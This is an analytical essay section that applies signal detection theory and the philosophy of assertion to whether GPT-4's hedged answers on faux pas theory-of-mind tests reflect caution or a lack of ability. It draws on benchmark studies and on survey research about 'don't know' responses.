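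Accuracy can hide a large difference in criterion even when a test contains both kinds of item. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether a model calls an external software tool when it should. Two small open models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, have almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely calls a tool even when it should, while Phi-3.5-mini calls one most of the time, often when it shouldn't. They are about equally good at distinguishing when a tool is needed, so gemma-2-9b would do better by calling tools more often and Phi-3.5-mini by calling them less.

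The caution hypothesis assumes that a model's threshold can move while its sensitivity stays the same. Dong and colleagues altered the internal activity of four language models to make them readier to act, then trained the original models to imitate the altered versions. The threshold moved, with no significant change in sensitivity. Rewording a question is a different kind of intervention, though, and could affect both threshold and sensitivity.

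### Two models with the same low score

Two hypothetical models show how misleading a gain on faux pas stories can be. Suppose a model gets a number from each story, positive if the story points to "didn't know" and negative if it points to "knew".

For Model A, the numbers from faux pas stories centre on +1 and those from knowledge-implied stories on −1, each with a spread of 1. The centres are two units apart, so d′ = 2, and Model A can tell the stories apart fairly well. But it is very cautious on the plain question. It says "no, she didn't know" only when the number is above +2, "yes, she knew" only when it is below −2, and "it is unclear" in between. A number of +2 is about 55 times as likely to come from a faux pas story as from a knowledge-implied one. Yet +2 is one unit above the faux pas average, and only 16% of faux pas stories exceed it.

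On the likelihood question, Model A uses a threshold of 0 and picks whichever answer the evidence favours. It now answers a faux pas story correctly unless the evidence from that story falls more than one unit below the average for faux pas stories, so the score rises to 84%.

Model B can't distinguish the two kinds of story. Both produce numbers centred on 0 with a spread of 1, so d′ = 0. On the plain question, it answers "didn't know" when the number is above +1 and "it is unclear" otherwise, and it also scores 16%. On the likelihood question, it answers "didn't know" when the number is above −2 and "knew" otherwise, and its score rises to 98%.

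| | Plain question, faux pas stories | Likelihood question, faux pas stories | Likelihood question, knowledge-implied stories | Likelihood question, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (d′ = 2) | 16% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Model B (d′ = 0) | 16% | 98% | 2% | 50% |

The evidence for hidden competence is weaker in Model B once the knowledge-implied stories are included. Model B gets nearly all of them wrong, and its average of 50% is what random guessing would produce. The faux pas stories alone would suggest the opposite, because Model B gains more from the new wording and ends up with a higher score.

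Moving Model B's threshold would not improve its expected score. If it answered "knew" more often, it would gain as many marks on one kind of story as it lost on the other. A test with equal numbers of opposite items therefore fixes the expected score of a model with no sensitivity at 50%, whatever its bias. A badly placed threshold would lower Model A's score, so accuracy on such a test can still understate ability, but it can't make Model B appear to have an ability that it lacks.

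Real models can combine some sensitivity with a strong bias. GPT-3.5's jump from almost nothing to around 90% on the faux pas stories resembles Model B's, but GPT-3.5 did respond to the remarks in the control, so its d′ was presumably above zero. Strachan and colleagues published chi-square tests rather than d′. Those tests show only that answers differed between versions, not how much of GPT-3.5's score came from reading the story and how much came from bias.

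The example also assumes that evidence has the same spread for both kinds of story, which may not hold for language models. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three models on factual questions over 168,000 trials and found unequal spreads in all of them. Plotting z(H) against z(F) as the threshold moves gives a slope of 1 if the spreads are equal. The models trained to follow instructions had slopes between 0.52 and 0.63, compared with roughly 0.8 in studies of human memory.

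With a slope of 0.6, moving the threshold to raise z(F) from −3 to −1 lowers the calculated d′ by 0.8, even though the evidence hasn't changed. A comparison of two wordings could therefore show a false difference in ability. Cacioli also found that raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, changed sensitivity as well as the criterion, so an intervention meant to change only a model's bias may also change its sensitivity.

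### Yes-or-no questions and two-alternative choices

The likelihood question offers two options, but this does not remove response bias. The two-alternative forced-choice task used in psychology comes close to removing it, but that task has a different structure. The respondent receives one item of each kind and has to say which is which, whereas in a yes-or-no task the respondent receives a single item and has to say which kind it is.

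In a real two-alternative version of the Michael story, the respondent would see two of Amanda's remarks side by side, the one about the awkward boy and the one about still writing poetry, and choose the case in which she was less likely to have known who he was. A general lean towards "didn't know" would add the same amount to both sides and cancel out, so only the difference between the two pieces of evidence would matter. With a d′ of 2, a respondent gets 92% of such choices right, compared with 84% for the best possible threshold in a yes-or-no task. With a d′ of 0, the respondent gets 50% right.

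By this definition the likelihood question is still a yes-or-no task, because the model sees only one story. Naming both options makes it harder for a model to reply "it is unclear" and prevents a preference for the word "yes" or "no" from deciding the answer, but a preference for "didn't know" still has its full effect.

Researchers can sometimes get the benefits of a two-alternative task from single items. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked open models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and recorded the probability each model gave each answer. He then calculated how often an AI text had a higher "AI" score than a human text. This share of correctly ordered pairs is the AUC, and d′ = √2 × z(AUC). The method needs no threshold, because a bias raises or lowers every score together and leaves their order unchanged.

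The written answers would have shown much less than the underlying scores. In 23 of the 36 conditions in Laubrock's main comparison, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. Counting right answers would hardly have distinguished these models, although their scores differed in how well they ordered the texts. Several even ordered them backwards, giving human texts the higher "AI" scores, which response bias cannot explain. Strachan's group could not examine such scores for the GPT models because it questioned them through a website that returned only text.

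Naming two options can also bias a model towards the option in a particular position. When Laubrock asked the open model OLMo 2 about short chat messages, it answered "AI" for 89% of them with the options in one order and for none with the order reversed. He therefore asked every question in both orders and averaged the results.

The supplement to Strachan and colleagues shows that "knew" came before "didn't know" in all 18 items of the belief likelihood test. Because the order was the same throughout, a preference for one position can't explain why GPT-4's answers differed between versions, but it could have raised or lowered the overall share of each answer. In the published examples from the earlier faux pas likelihood test, the right answer came last, so a model that always chose the last option would have scored 100% on them.

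Dong and colleagues used a similar check for preferences between answer words. Their main question was whether using a tool would be a wise choice, and most models answered "no" too often. They then asked 16 models the reverse, for example whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant going ahead. In four models, the apparent caution was mostly a preference for the word "no". The other twelve were reluctant to act under both wordings.

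The same study builds a larger set of opposite items from units that combine two tools with two situations. For example, a humidifier is the right choice for a very dry room and the wrong one for a dangerously wet room, and the reverse is true of an industrial dehumidifier. All four questions require the same knowledge about the tools, and a model has to read the situation to get them right. Across the 1,880 questions, every situation has as many "yes" as "no" answers, so a model that always gives the same answer can't do well.

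### How much six stories can support

The belief likelihood test had only six stories. Strachan and colleagues pooled 15 replies to each, which gave 90 replies per version, and the chi-square test treats those 90 as independent. But repeated answers from the same model to the same story tend to resemble each other, so the replies are not independent. More repetitions give a better estimate of how the model answers these six stories, but not of how it would answer other stories.

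In the extreme case where all 15 repetitions of an item were identical, 90 replies would contain no more information than six, and each chi-square for the models would shrink by a factor of 15. GPT-4's chi-squares of 109 and 18.1 would fall to about 7 and 1.2. Of the five significant results for the models, only GPT-4's difference between faux pas and neutral stories would still be significant at the 5% level. The actual loss of information is smaller, since GPT-4's unsure counts of 6, 42 and 17 are not multiples of 15, so its repetitions can't all have been identical. But the published probabilities, some below one in a billion, greatly overstate how confidently one can generalize to new stories.

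Laubrock handles the same problem by keeping related items together. His 103 newspaper segments come from 14 articles, so he estimates uncertainty by drawing whole articles at random rather than single segments. For six stories, a simpler option is to count how many changed in the predicted direction. If all six did, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 64, which is respectable evidence. The replies are public, so anyone can do the count.

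The small sample also weakens the negative result for LLaMA2-70B. A non-significant difference doesn't show that there is no difference. Strachan and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 0.56 for the comparison between neutral and knowledge-implied stories, so the data are only about 1.8 times as probable under the hypothesis of no difference as under the hypothesis of a difference. That is very weak evidence that the remarks implying knowledge had no effect on LLaMA2-70B's answers, and some of them may have had one.

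Some of those remarks are also less clear than others. When Jim invites his colleagues to his parents' restaurant and Ann replies that she doesn't want his parents to assume they're dating, she obviously knows whose restaurant it is. Matt's remark that he can't wait to indulge his sweet tooth at Christmas is a much weaker sign that he knows his sister has bought him sweets. In another story, Emma hears a customer's old hit on the radio of the café where she works, switches it off and then says that she loves the song. Switching it off belongs to the faux pas version, where she hates the song, and makes little sense in the version meant to show she recognized the singer. Some of GPT-4's 17 unsure replies may reflect stories like these.

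The stories also include no deliberate insults. The speaker disparages something in every faux pas version, and nobody does in the other versions, so a model could identify the faux pas stories by tone without considering what the speaker knew. The neutral versions partly address this problem, because neither they nor the versions that imply knowledge contain insults, and GPT-4 still treated the two differently. But the test can't show whether GPT-4 would recognize that a speaker knew whose car it was and called it ugly to be cruel.

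The most serious omission for the caution hypothesis is that Strachan and colleagues asked only the likelihood question about the three versions, and never the plain question "Did Amanda know that Michael was the boy from her English class?" As a result, nobody knows whether GPT-4 would have hedged on these stories. The control rules out the simplest alternative explanation for GPT-4's perfect score, because it shows that the model's answers to the likelihood question depended on the story. But it doesn't show that the model had the same ability when it answered the plain question.

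Model A illustrates what the missing data could have shown. On the plain question, it answers "didn't know" for 16% of faux pas stories and about 0.1% of knowledge-implied ones. The corresponding z values are −1 and −3, which give a d′ of 2, the same as on the likelihood question. Only its criterion differs, falling from 2 on the plain question to 0 on the likelihood question. If GPT-4 had shown the same sensitivity under both wordings, this would have been direct evidence that it was being cautious on the plain question. If its sensitivity had been much lower on the plain question, then the new wording would have done more than reduce its caution.

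## Judging something likelier and asserting it

Even if GPT-4 showed the same sensitivity under both wordings, its non-committal answers would not necessarily be mistakes. "Is it more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know?" has a right answer as soon as one possibility is slightly more probable than the other, but a careful speaker may want to be much more than 51% sure before answering "Did Lisa know the curtains were new?" with a flat yes or no.

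A respondent's commitment threshold is how probable an answer must be before the respondent will state it. In signal detection terms, raising this threshold moves the criterion. If a model is 85% sure that Lisa didn't know, and its threshold is 90%, it will decline to answer the plain question and then answer the likelihood question correctly, as GPT-4 did, with neither reply being an error.

### A threshold that follows from a penalty

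A marking rule can determine what the threshold should be. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier paper from Kalai's group, proposes adding an instruction to benchmark questions: answer only if you are more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point when t is 0.5 and 9 points when t is 0.9. (For t = 0.75 the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2, evidently a slip.)

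If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. Abstaining always scores 0, so answering beats abstaining exactly when the model's confidence exceeds the stated target. The table gives the average score for answering at three levels of confidence.

| Probability of being right | t = 0 (no penalty) | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
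|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.80 | −3.50 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The model that is 85% sure Lisa didn't know would lose half a point on average by saying "no" under the strictest rule, so it is right to abstain. On the likelihood question, it only has to compare 0.85 with 0.15. Its answer, "It is more likely that she didn't know," is a judgment of the evidence, so it would remain sound even if a sequel revealed that Lisa knew, just as a dry day doesn't refute a forecast of an 85% chance of rain. The model can therefore be nearly certain of the comparison while only 85% sure about Lisa, and could state the comparison even under a heavy penalty for errors.

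A model will give the same pair of replies at any probability between one half and its threshold for asserting something. GPT-4's perfect score on the likelihood question is evidence that it ranked "didn't know" above "knew" in all 15 stories, but not of how large the margin was. A model that was 55% sure each time and always named the likelier option would also score 100%, and at 55%, "it is unclear" is a fair description of the evidence. The term hyperconservatism implies that the model was too cautious. Showing that would require an estimate of its confidence and some reason to think its threshold was too high, and the experiment provided neither.

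Asking for a percentage would help with the first, but a stated 85% is informative only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 85% of the answers it gives with 85% confidence are right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning, and warns that models may lose it in later training. Strachan's group tested the chat version, which had been through that training.

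The marking in the faux pas test corresponds to t = 0, so a respondent should always answer. The 2025 paper suggests telling models this by instructing them to make their best guess as if they were taking an exam. The question about Lisa contains no such instruction. People taking a test probably assume they should pick an answer, since most exams work that way, and test-takers are usually told when errors are penalized, as in India's JEE and formerly the American SAT. A chat model trained to avoid unsupported claims may instead default to withholding an answer.

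Stating the target would test the caution hypothesis more directly than changing the question does. One could ask whether Lisa knew, once with a target of 0.5 and once with 0.9. A cautious model that ranks "didn't know" first should answer "no" at the lower target, though it might still abstain at the higher one. If it abstained at both, the result would be hard to interpret, because models may not adapt well to stated targets. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to train a model to adapt to them, whose developers reported that it didn't learn to behave differently at different targets. The paper proposes a new training method to fix that.

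### What a flat "no" claims

Philosophers have argued for decades about how sure someone must be to believe a claim, and whether asserting it requires more confidence. The simplest view of belief, the Lockean thesis, is that you should believe any proposition you are confident enough in. A reader who is 85% sure that Lisa didn't know should believe it if the threshold is 80%, but suspend judgment if the threshold is 90%.

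Asserting something seems to require more than judging it likelier. Timothy Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that one should assert only what one knows. In a well-known argument for this, a friend holds one of millions of lottery tickets, the draw has taken place, and neither of you has heard the result. If you tell her flatly, "Your ticket didn't win," you are almost certainly right, but she could fairly complain on learning that you were only going by the odds. Adding more tickets can raise the probability as close to 100% as you like, but it doesn't seem to make the statement any more proper. It would have been fine to say, "Your ticket almost certainly didn't win."

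If this is right, no probability short of certainty is enough by itself to justify a flat answer, and the arithmetic of penalties leaves out something that matters in ordinary speech, the kind of evidence a speaker has. A reader of the curtains story who sees that Lisa would hardly insult her best friend's new purchase has an explanation of this particular remark, and might reasonably claim to know that she was unaware. A reader who relies only on the general fact that most tactless remarks are accidents has evidence like the odds in a lottery, and could properly reply "the story doesn't say" even if the odds were very good.

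This is a problem for the caution hypothesis. GPT-4 could have ranked the options correctly on the second kind of evidence, and its reluctance to say "no" would then have reflected a real gap in its grasp of the story. The reasons it gave with its correct answers don't rule this out, because they seldom did more than restate events. But the knowledge norm is controversial. Some philosophers think a well-supported belief is enough for assertion, and on their view the second reader could also say "no".

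Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016) argue in *Belief is weak* that believing something, in the everyday sense, requires much less evidence than asserting it. For example, a speaker can sensibly say "I'm not sure it will rain, but I think it will", while "It will rain, but I'm not sure it will" sounds like a retraction.

Their view suggests a wording between the plain question and the likelihood question: "Do you think Lisa knew the curtains were new?" A respondent who is 85% sure she didn't could reply "I don't think so" but still be unwilling to say "no". This wording has the advantage of lowering the standard for answering without spelling out "didn't know" as an option. Strachan and colleagues do not report trying it, but if it had stopped GPT-4 from hedging, the result would have pointed more clearly to caution about assertion.

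Not everyone accepts that belief is weak. Clarke argues in *Strong Belief is Ordinary* that the case for weak belief depends on how "believe" and "think" behave in a couple of linguistic tests, and that other everyday expressions for belief fail those tests. *A Puzzle About Weak Belief* argues that the view has difficulty accounting for beliefs about conditionals, such as the belief that the match will be off if it rains. But the proposed wording only requires that "I think" softens a claim in conversation, which one can accept without settling what belief is.

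### Guesses depend on the question

The likelihood question calls for something close to a guess, and how good a guess is doesn't depend only on how probable it is. *Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021) gives the example of Latif, who is choosing between four law schools. Going by past applicants, the chances are 38% for Yale, 30% for Harvard, 20% for Stanford and 12% for NYU. "Yale" is a good guess about where he will go, even though he will more likely go somewhere else. "Yale or Harvard" is also fine. "Yale or Stanford" is an odd guess, although at 58% it is much more probable than "Yale" alone. A simple probability threshold can't explain this, because any threshold low enough to allow "Yale" would also allow "Yale or Stanford".

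Their explanation is that a guesser trades accuracy against informativeness. They measure informativeness by the share of possible answers that a guess rules out, written Q, and score a guess as

P × J^Q

where P is the probability that the guess is true and J, which is at least 1, is the weight the guesser puts on being informative. "One of those four" rules nothing out and is certain to be true, so it scores 1 whatever J is. It is the best choice when J is below about 1.67. "Yale" becomes the best only when J exceeds 10.25.

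In the curtains story, this formula gives a threshold for committing to an answer. "It is unclear" rules out neither possibility and scores 1. "She didn't know" rules out one of the two, so it scores P × √J, which is greater than 1 when P is greater than 1/√J. A J of about 1.23 gives a threshold of 90%. When J is above 4, the threshold is below one half, so naming the more likely option always scores higher. On this account, a non-committal answer is a permissible guess by someone who cares little about being informative. The likelihood question could work by showing that the asker wants an informative answer. In that case, GPT-4's knowledge of the story would be the same under either wording.

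Dorst and Mandelkern also distinguish having a guess from saying it aloud. If someone threatens to punch you for a wrong answer, it makes sense to keep quiet, but you may still have a guess. The caution hypothesis is very similar, with GPT-4 as the guesser and training in place of the threat. But their theory describes how rational guessers behave, so it can't establish that a silent model has a guess. Skipper, in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, accepts the trade-off but argues that their formula violates some plausible constraints, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact threshold it implies.

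A more practical lesson is that the best guess changes with the question. Someone who guesses "Yale" when asked where Latif will go should answer "no" when asked whether he will go to Yale, since the chance is only 38%. The same can happen when researchers recast benchmark items. Suppose a reader gives four explanations for Richard's remark about the toy aeroplane:

- he forgot who gave it to him (40%)
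- he was joking (25%)
- he wanted to hurt James (20%)
- he thought James wouldn't mind (15%)

The answer to "What is the most likely explanation?" is "he forgot", which matches the key. But the other three explanations, in which he remembered, add up to 60%, so the answer to "Is it more likely that he remembered or didn't remember?" is "he remembered", which contradicts the key. Both answers follow from the same probabilities.

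This affects the scoring of the faux pas likelihood test. A model that got the comparison wrong could still earn a point by naming forgetting as the most likely explanation in the follow-up prompt. In one respect the follow-up requires less of the model, because the most likely explanation can have a probability well under one half. The two kinds of recast item therefore aren't interchangeable, and a model that answers them differently has not necessarily contradicted itself. Such a pair of guesses may still not be fully rational. Teague, in *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry*, argues that two plausible requirements conflict here. One is that a best guess is the answer one judges most likely, and the other is that guesses to open and yes-or-no questions should fit together.

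### When "it is unclear" is a good answer

The referee who defended GPT-4 in the case of Uncle Tom and the apple pie didn't think the model had been too cautious. In the real case with the banana cake, according to the reviews published by Nature Human Behaviour, the person who had baked it took offence and also admitted making a mistake. A tactless remark can hurt someone whether or not the speaker knew the facts, so GPT-4 could correctly say that a listener would be hurt and still have no answer to whether the speaker knew.

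Strachan and colleagues replied that people's intuitions vary, particularly when a story resembles something in the reader's own life, and that this makes large human samples more important. About 40 of the 51 participants (78.40%) agreed with the answer key on the pie story, and about 47 (92.16%) agreed with it on the curtains story.

The reply shows what most people say, but it doesn't show that "unclear" is wrong, because a rate of agreement is not a probability that the answer is true. If every reader were 60% sure that Tom didn't know and picked the more likely option, agreement would be 100%. Even so, the rates are a rough guide to how clear each story is. If a model's confidence matched these rates and its target were 0.9, it would lose an expected 1.16 points by answering the pie question and gain an expected 0.22 by answering the curtains question, so it should abstain on the first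 and answer the second. By this standard, GPT-4's hedge looks reasonable on the pie story and slightly too cautious on the curtains story.

According to the researchers' reply, non-committal answers were "virtually non-existent" in the human data, so most of the 11 or so people who missed the pie item must have said that Tom did know. They were just as willing to commit as the majority, on a story that divided readers. If the test had subtracted nine points for an error, a respondent who wrote "unclear" would have beaten the human average on that item. So the human score partly measures how willing people are to answer, and GPT-4's lower score doesn't by itself show worse judgment.

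Caution is clearly an error if the instructions say that wrong answers carry no penalty, or if the respondent's confidence is above any threshold the situation could justify. Otherwise, whether it is an error depends on the consequences of a mistake. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* makes a related point that a benchmark's ideal penalty would reflect real harms, which differ between applications and users, and that without a stated threshold no single model can be the best for everyone unless it is always right.

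A better criticism of GPT-4 is that it seldom said "probably not", an answer it could have given under any reasonable standard for how confident it must be to say a flat "no". If the model had judged some options likelier than others, it was unhelpful not to say so, even where a flat answer would have claimed too much.

In replying to the objection about hints, Strachan and colleagues gave another reason for treating the hedges as a shortcoming. The hinting test only invites speculation, they wrote, while the faux pas test requires using that speculation to commit to a conclusion. They argued that this commitment is necessary for using theory of mind to predict what others will do. They pointed to other work in which GPT-4 struggled to turn ideas about characters' mental states into strategies for action.

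The distinction is fair, but it stretches the word "commit". A person can act on a probability without asserting anything. Jill's mother, thinking it 85% likely that Lisa didn't know, might advise Jill to mention casually that the curtains are new and see how Lisa reacts. That is good advice even though her mother hasn't decided what Lisa knew. If GPT-4 can't get from mental states to actions, the cause is a limit on its ability rather than caution about flat statements.

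### Whether models understand "more likely"

The argument so far depends on a model understanding the comparison when it answers the likelihood question. Recent evidence gives some reason to check this. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on 14,320 short English questions about words such as "might", "probably" and "certain", built from 15 templates. In one valid inference, the model is told that Savir is probably going to be at the party and asked whether it is true that he might be. In an invalid one from the same premise, it is asked whether it is therefore certain that he will be. Every item also has a negated version ("Is it false that ...?"), which reverses the correct answer.

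Because "yes" is correct for some items and "no" for the others, the researchers could separate understanding from response bias. They averaged each model's accuracy separately for the "yes" items and the "no" items, and called the lower average its competence floor. A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0, and one that answers by coin flip has a floor of about 0.5. Only 9 of the 29 models exceeded 0.5, and the best, Google's Gemma 4 31B, reached 0.675. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.570 and GPT-5.4-mini 0.455.

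Many models leaned heavily towards one answer, some towards "yes" and others towards "no". The smallest Qwen 3 model said "yes" to almost everything. In affirmative questions it accepted 99.7% of the valid inferences but rejected only 3% of the invalid ones, and its overall accuracy was still 54.8%. The smallest Gemma 4 model leaned strongly towards "no". On whether "might" implies "probably", 12 models leaned towards "yes" and 17 towards "no", so the answers seem to have depended more on the model than on the inference.

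The results for the stronger models are less alarming than their floors suggest. Much of their trouble came from negated questions, especially "Does it not follow that ...?", which the models as a whole answered correctly only 29% of the time. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that questions with "not" can sound rhetorical. A speaker might answer "yes" to mean that it does follow, which the key counts as an error. On the affirmative questions alone, again using the lower of a model's two scores, Gemma 4 31B gets 98% and Opus 4.7 gets 87%. The researchers point out that only 10 models score above one half on this measure, so negation explains much of what went wrong for the best models but not the failures of the weaker ones.

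Three templates bear most closely on likelihood questions:

| Inference | Valid? | Accuracy, all models together |
|---|---|---|
| From "might" to "probably" | No | 45% |
| From "probably" to "certain" | No | 68% |
| If A is at least as likely to come as B, and B is at least as likely to come as not, then so is A | Yes | 60% |

The second result matters for the idea of a commitment threshold, because a model that treats "probably" as equivalent to "certain" can hardly be declining to give a flat answer because the answer is only probable. The third result uses the same comparison as the likelihood question, between something happening and not happening. An average of 60% is poor for a one-step inference, though it includes several very small models.

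The benchmark is limited evidence about likelihood questions because its items test what follows from a stated probability, whereas the faux pas items require judging which possibility a story makes more probable. Hasan and colleagues also turned extended reasoning off or to its lowest setting where they could, took the first word of the answer as the verdict, and had no human baseline. They didn't test GPT-4, but they describe an earlier study of "might" and "must" in which it was the strongest model and still gave logically inconsistent judgments. The belief likelihood test is better evidence about GPT-4. In that test, the model's answers to the comparison changed in the expected directions when the speaker's remark changed. It would be unsafe to assume the same of a small model without running that kind of control.

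### Do models withhold rankings they have?

An experiment would support the caution hypothesis if it showed a model ranking one option as likelier and then declining to say so. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) might seem to do this. Vitali and Banaji tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on problems where the statistically sound answer may sound sexist. In their first experiment, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model estimates the chance of each arrangement, is told that the man (or the woman) recently performed surgery, and estimates again.

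Both models readily gave estimates, which were close to what probability theory prescribes from their own figures. In one version of the procedure, all 210 of Claude's final estimates were 100%. But when the researchers described a person who had reasoned the same way, the models hypocritically judged that person's competence and morality even more harshly than people had in a 2019 study.

The models stated their own ranking but condemned someone else for stating it. Those two judgments are inconsistent, but this isn't caution in the sense used here. The closest thing to a withheld answer was GPT-4o's refusal to give a value for one prompt, which the researchers had to reword. That refusal doesn't show which option the model would have ranked higher.

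The prompts also left little room for caution because they told the models to reply with two numbers in an exact layout. A model that condemns people for stating such estimates might be less likely to volunteer its own in an ordinary conversation. One could test this by asking the same model in a new chat whether the man is the doctor, allowing "I can't tell" as an answer, and comparing its reply with the percentages it gives when the format requires them.

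## What happens when "don't know" is followed by a forced choice

A respondent who has no idea will still give an answer if the format requires one, and the likelihood question comes close to requiring one. A model that hedged on the plain question may now guess, and with two options about half of its guesses will be right. So almost any model that used to hedge should score higher, whether or not it can work out the answers.

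### How much guessing adds

Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 plain questions right and gives a non-committal answer to the other 80. On the likelihood questions, it gets the same 20 right and guesses at random between two options for the rest. About 40 of those 80 guesses are correct, so its score rises from 20% to about 60% through guessing alone. Only a score above 60% would be evidence of ability that the plain questions missed.

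In general, if r is the share of plain questions that the model got right, u the share it hedged on, and k the number of options, guessing alone should produce a score of

r + u/k

The excess over this baseline gives a rough estimate of how much the model was holding back. If S is the new score, the model got a fraction a = (S − r)/u of the hedged items right. If it either works out an item or guesses blindly between two options, it could work out a fraction 2a − 1 of the hedged items.

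| Score on the likelihood questions | Accuracy on the 80 hedged items | Share of the 80 it could work out |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0% |
| 70% | 62.5% | 25% |
| 80% | 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 75% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

In a rise from 20% to 80%, 40 points are hidden ability and 20 are lucky guesses. But the last column depends on the all-or-nothing assumption. A model that slightly favored the right answer on every item could get 75% of them right without being sure of any.

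Random guessing gets 48 or more of the 80 hedged items right about one time in twenty, so a total score below 68% is still weak evidence. The new wording can also change answers that were right before, so it is safer to mark the hedged items separately than to compare totals.

Both GPT models beat the guessing baseline in the faux pas test. GPT-4 scored about 60% on the plain question, and nearly all its other answers were non-committal. Guessing on those would have raised its score to about 80%, but it scored 100% on the likelihood question. GPT-3.5 started near zero, so guessing would have raised its score to about 50%, but it reached around 90%. Random guessing isn't a credible explanation for either result. However, a fixed preference for "didn't know" would also beat the baseline, because that was the right answer to every story.

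### What surveys found behind "don't know"

Political scientists had the same problem with public surveys, which often test political knowledge with short factual items. Cor and Sood's *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting* lists one from a 1995 British poll, a question about whether it is true that Britain's income tax rates are decided in Brussels. If many people say "don't know", the public looks ignorant. Jeffery Mondak argued that this was partly an artefact of personality. Some people are readier to guess than others, so offering a "don't know" option understates what the public knows and distorts comparisons between groups. He recommended multiple-choice items that don't explicitly offer "don't know", as in educational testing.

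Part of this argument holds even if nobody is hiding knowledge, because forcing a choice can still make a comparison fairer. Suppose two people each know the answers to four of ten true-or-false questions. The cautious one says "don't know" to the other six and scores 4, while the bold one guesses and scores 7 on average. If both have to answer everything, both average 7 and the false difference between them disappears, though each still knows only four answers. The same applies to two language models that hedge at different rates.

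Mondak also claimed that "don't know" conceals partial knowledge. Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2008) tested this in *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* by asking people who had chosen "don't know" for their best guess. Because the guesses came from the same people on the same items they had declined to answer, researchers could compare them directly with chance. The guesses were statistically no better than chance. Sturgis and colleagues advised caution about adopting Mondak's recommendations.

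In two national survey experiments, Robert Luskin and John Bullock (2011) varied whether the survey discouraged "don't know" and compared the resulting scores. Discouraging it made the public look better informed. But in a passage quoted by the blog post *Don't Know means, apparently, Don't Know* (2011), they concluded that the improvement was slight for open-ended questions and spurious for closed-ended ones, and that discouraging "don't know" did not reveal "large caches of hidden knowledge".

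Luskin and Bullock's contrast between open-ended and closed-ended questions is useful for recast benchmark items. Few people who don't know which agency sets electricity rates in Texas will guess its name, but a blind guess will pick it from a list of four one time in four. Guessing alone can therefore produce a large gain on closed-ended questions, but it adds almost nothing on open-ended ones, where even a small gain suggests some knowledge. The follow-up in the faux pas experiment was open-ended, so it had the same advantage.

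Miller and Orr (2008), in *Experimenting with a ‘Third Way’ in Political Knowledge Estimation*, compared three versions of a web survey, which encouraged "don't know", discouraged it or left it out. Estimates of political knowledge were highest when the option was missing. Miller and Orr favour that design because it removes the influence of personality on who guesses, which seems right. But blind guessing would also raise estimates most in that version, so the higher estimates don't by themselves show that respondents knew more.

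When forced guesses in these experiments are no better than chance, that rules out a large amount of hidden knowledge but not a small amount. Cor and Sood, drawing on several studies including the two tests of Mondak's claim, estimate that roughly 3% of people who know an answer still mark "don't know". Suppose half the public knows a fact, 3% of those people say "don't know", and 30% of all respondents give that answer. Then one "don't know" in twenty comes from someone who knows. Forced to choose between two options, the whole "don't know" group would be right 52.5% of the time. A survey would need around 1,500 such guesses to have even a one-in-two chance of distinguishing that rate from 50%.

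Jessee (2015), in *"Don't Know" Responses, Personality, and the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, examined whether "don't know" conceals partial knowledge, but did not force anyone to guess. He used a statistical model that estimates how knowledgeable each respondent is and how that relates to giving a right answer, a wrong answer or "don't know". If "don't know" concealed partial knowledge, the people who said it should be more knowledgeable than those who answered wrongly and less knowledgeable than those who answered correctly, but the model placed them below both groups. The result held for high and low scorers on each of five common personality measures, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a knowledgeable but timid respondent. However, it concerns people's political knowledge in general, so someone who knows little overall could still have a correct hunch about one item.

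### Respondents who had learned to avoid errors

*Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option* (Brown and Pope, 2021) repeated Luskin and Bullock's experiment, which had used live interviews, on three online platforms. Two of them, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study and Google Surveys, gave the original result. But on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small tasks for pay, respondents said "don't know" to questions whose answers they knew.

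Brown and Pope attribute the difference to experience. Mechanical Turk workers regularly meet attention checks and other quality controls, which teach them to avoid errors. People were not randomly assigned to the platform, so other differences between its workers and the general public could also have contributed. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it is the best human parallel to the caution hypothesis. A chat model that has learned to avoid unsupported claims is more like these workers than like a poll respondent.

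So the survey evidence doesn't give a single rate of hidden knowledge to expect in models. The rate depends on what respondents have learned about the consequences of errors, and probably also on the subject of the question. Someone who has never heard where British tax rates are set has almost nothing to guess from, while a reader of the curtains story has all the relevant events on the page. A reader who hedges about the story is therefore more likely to have some leaning than a voter who hedges about tax rates. The faux pas test can't supply the human comparison, because almost nobody in its human sample gave a non-committal answer.

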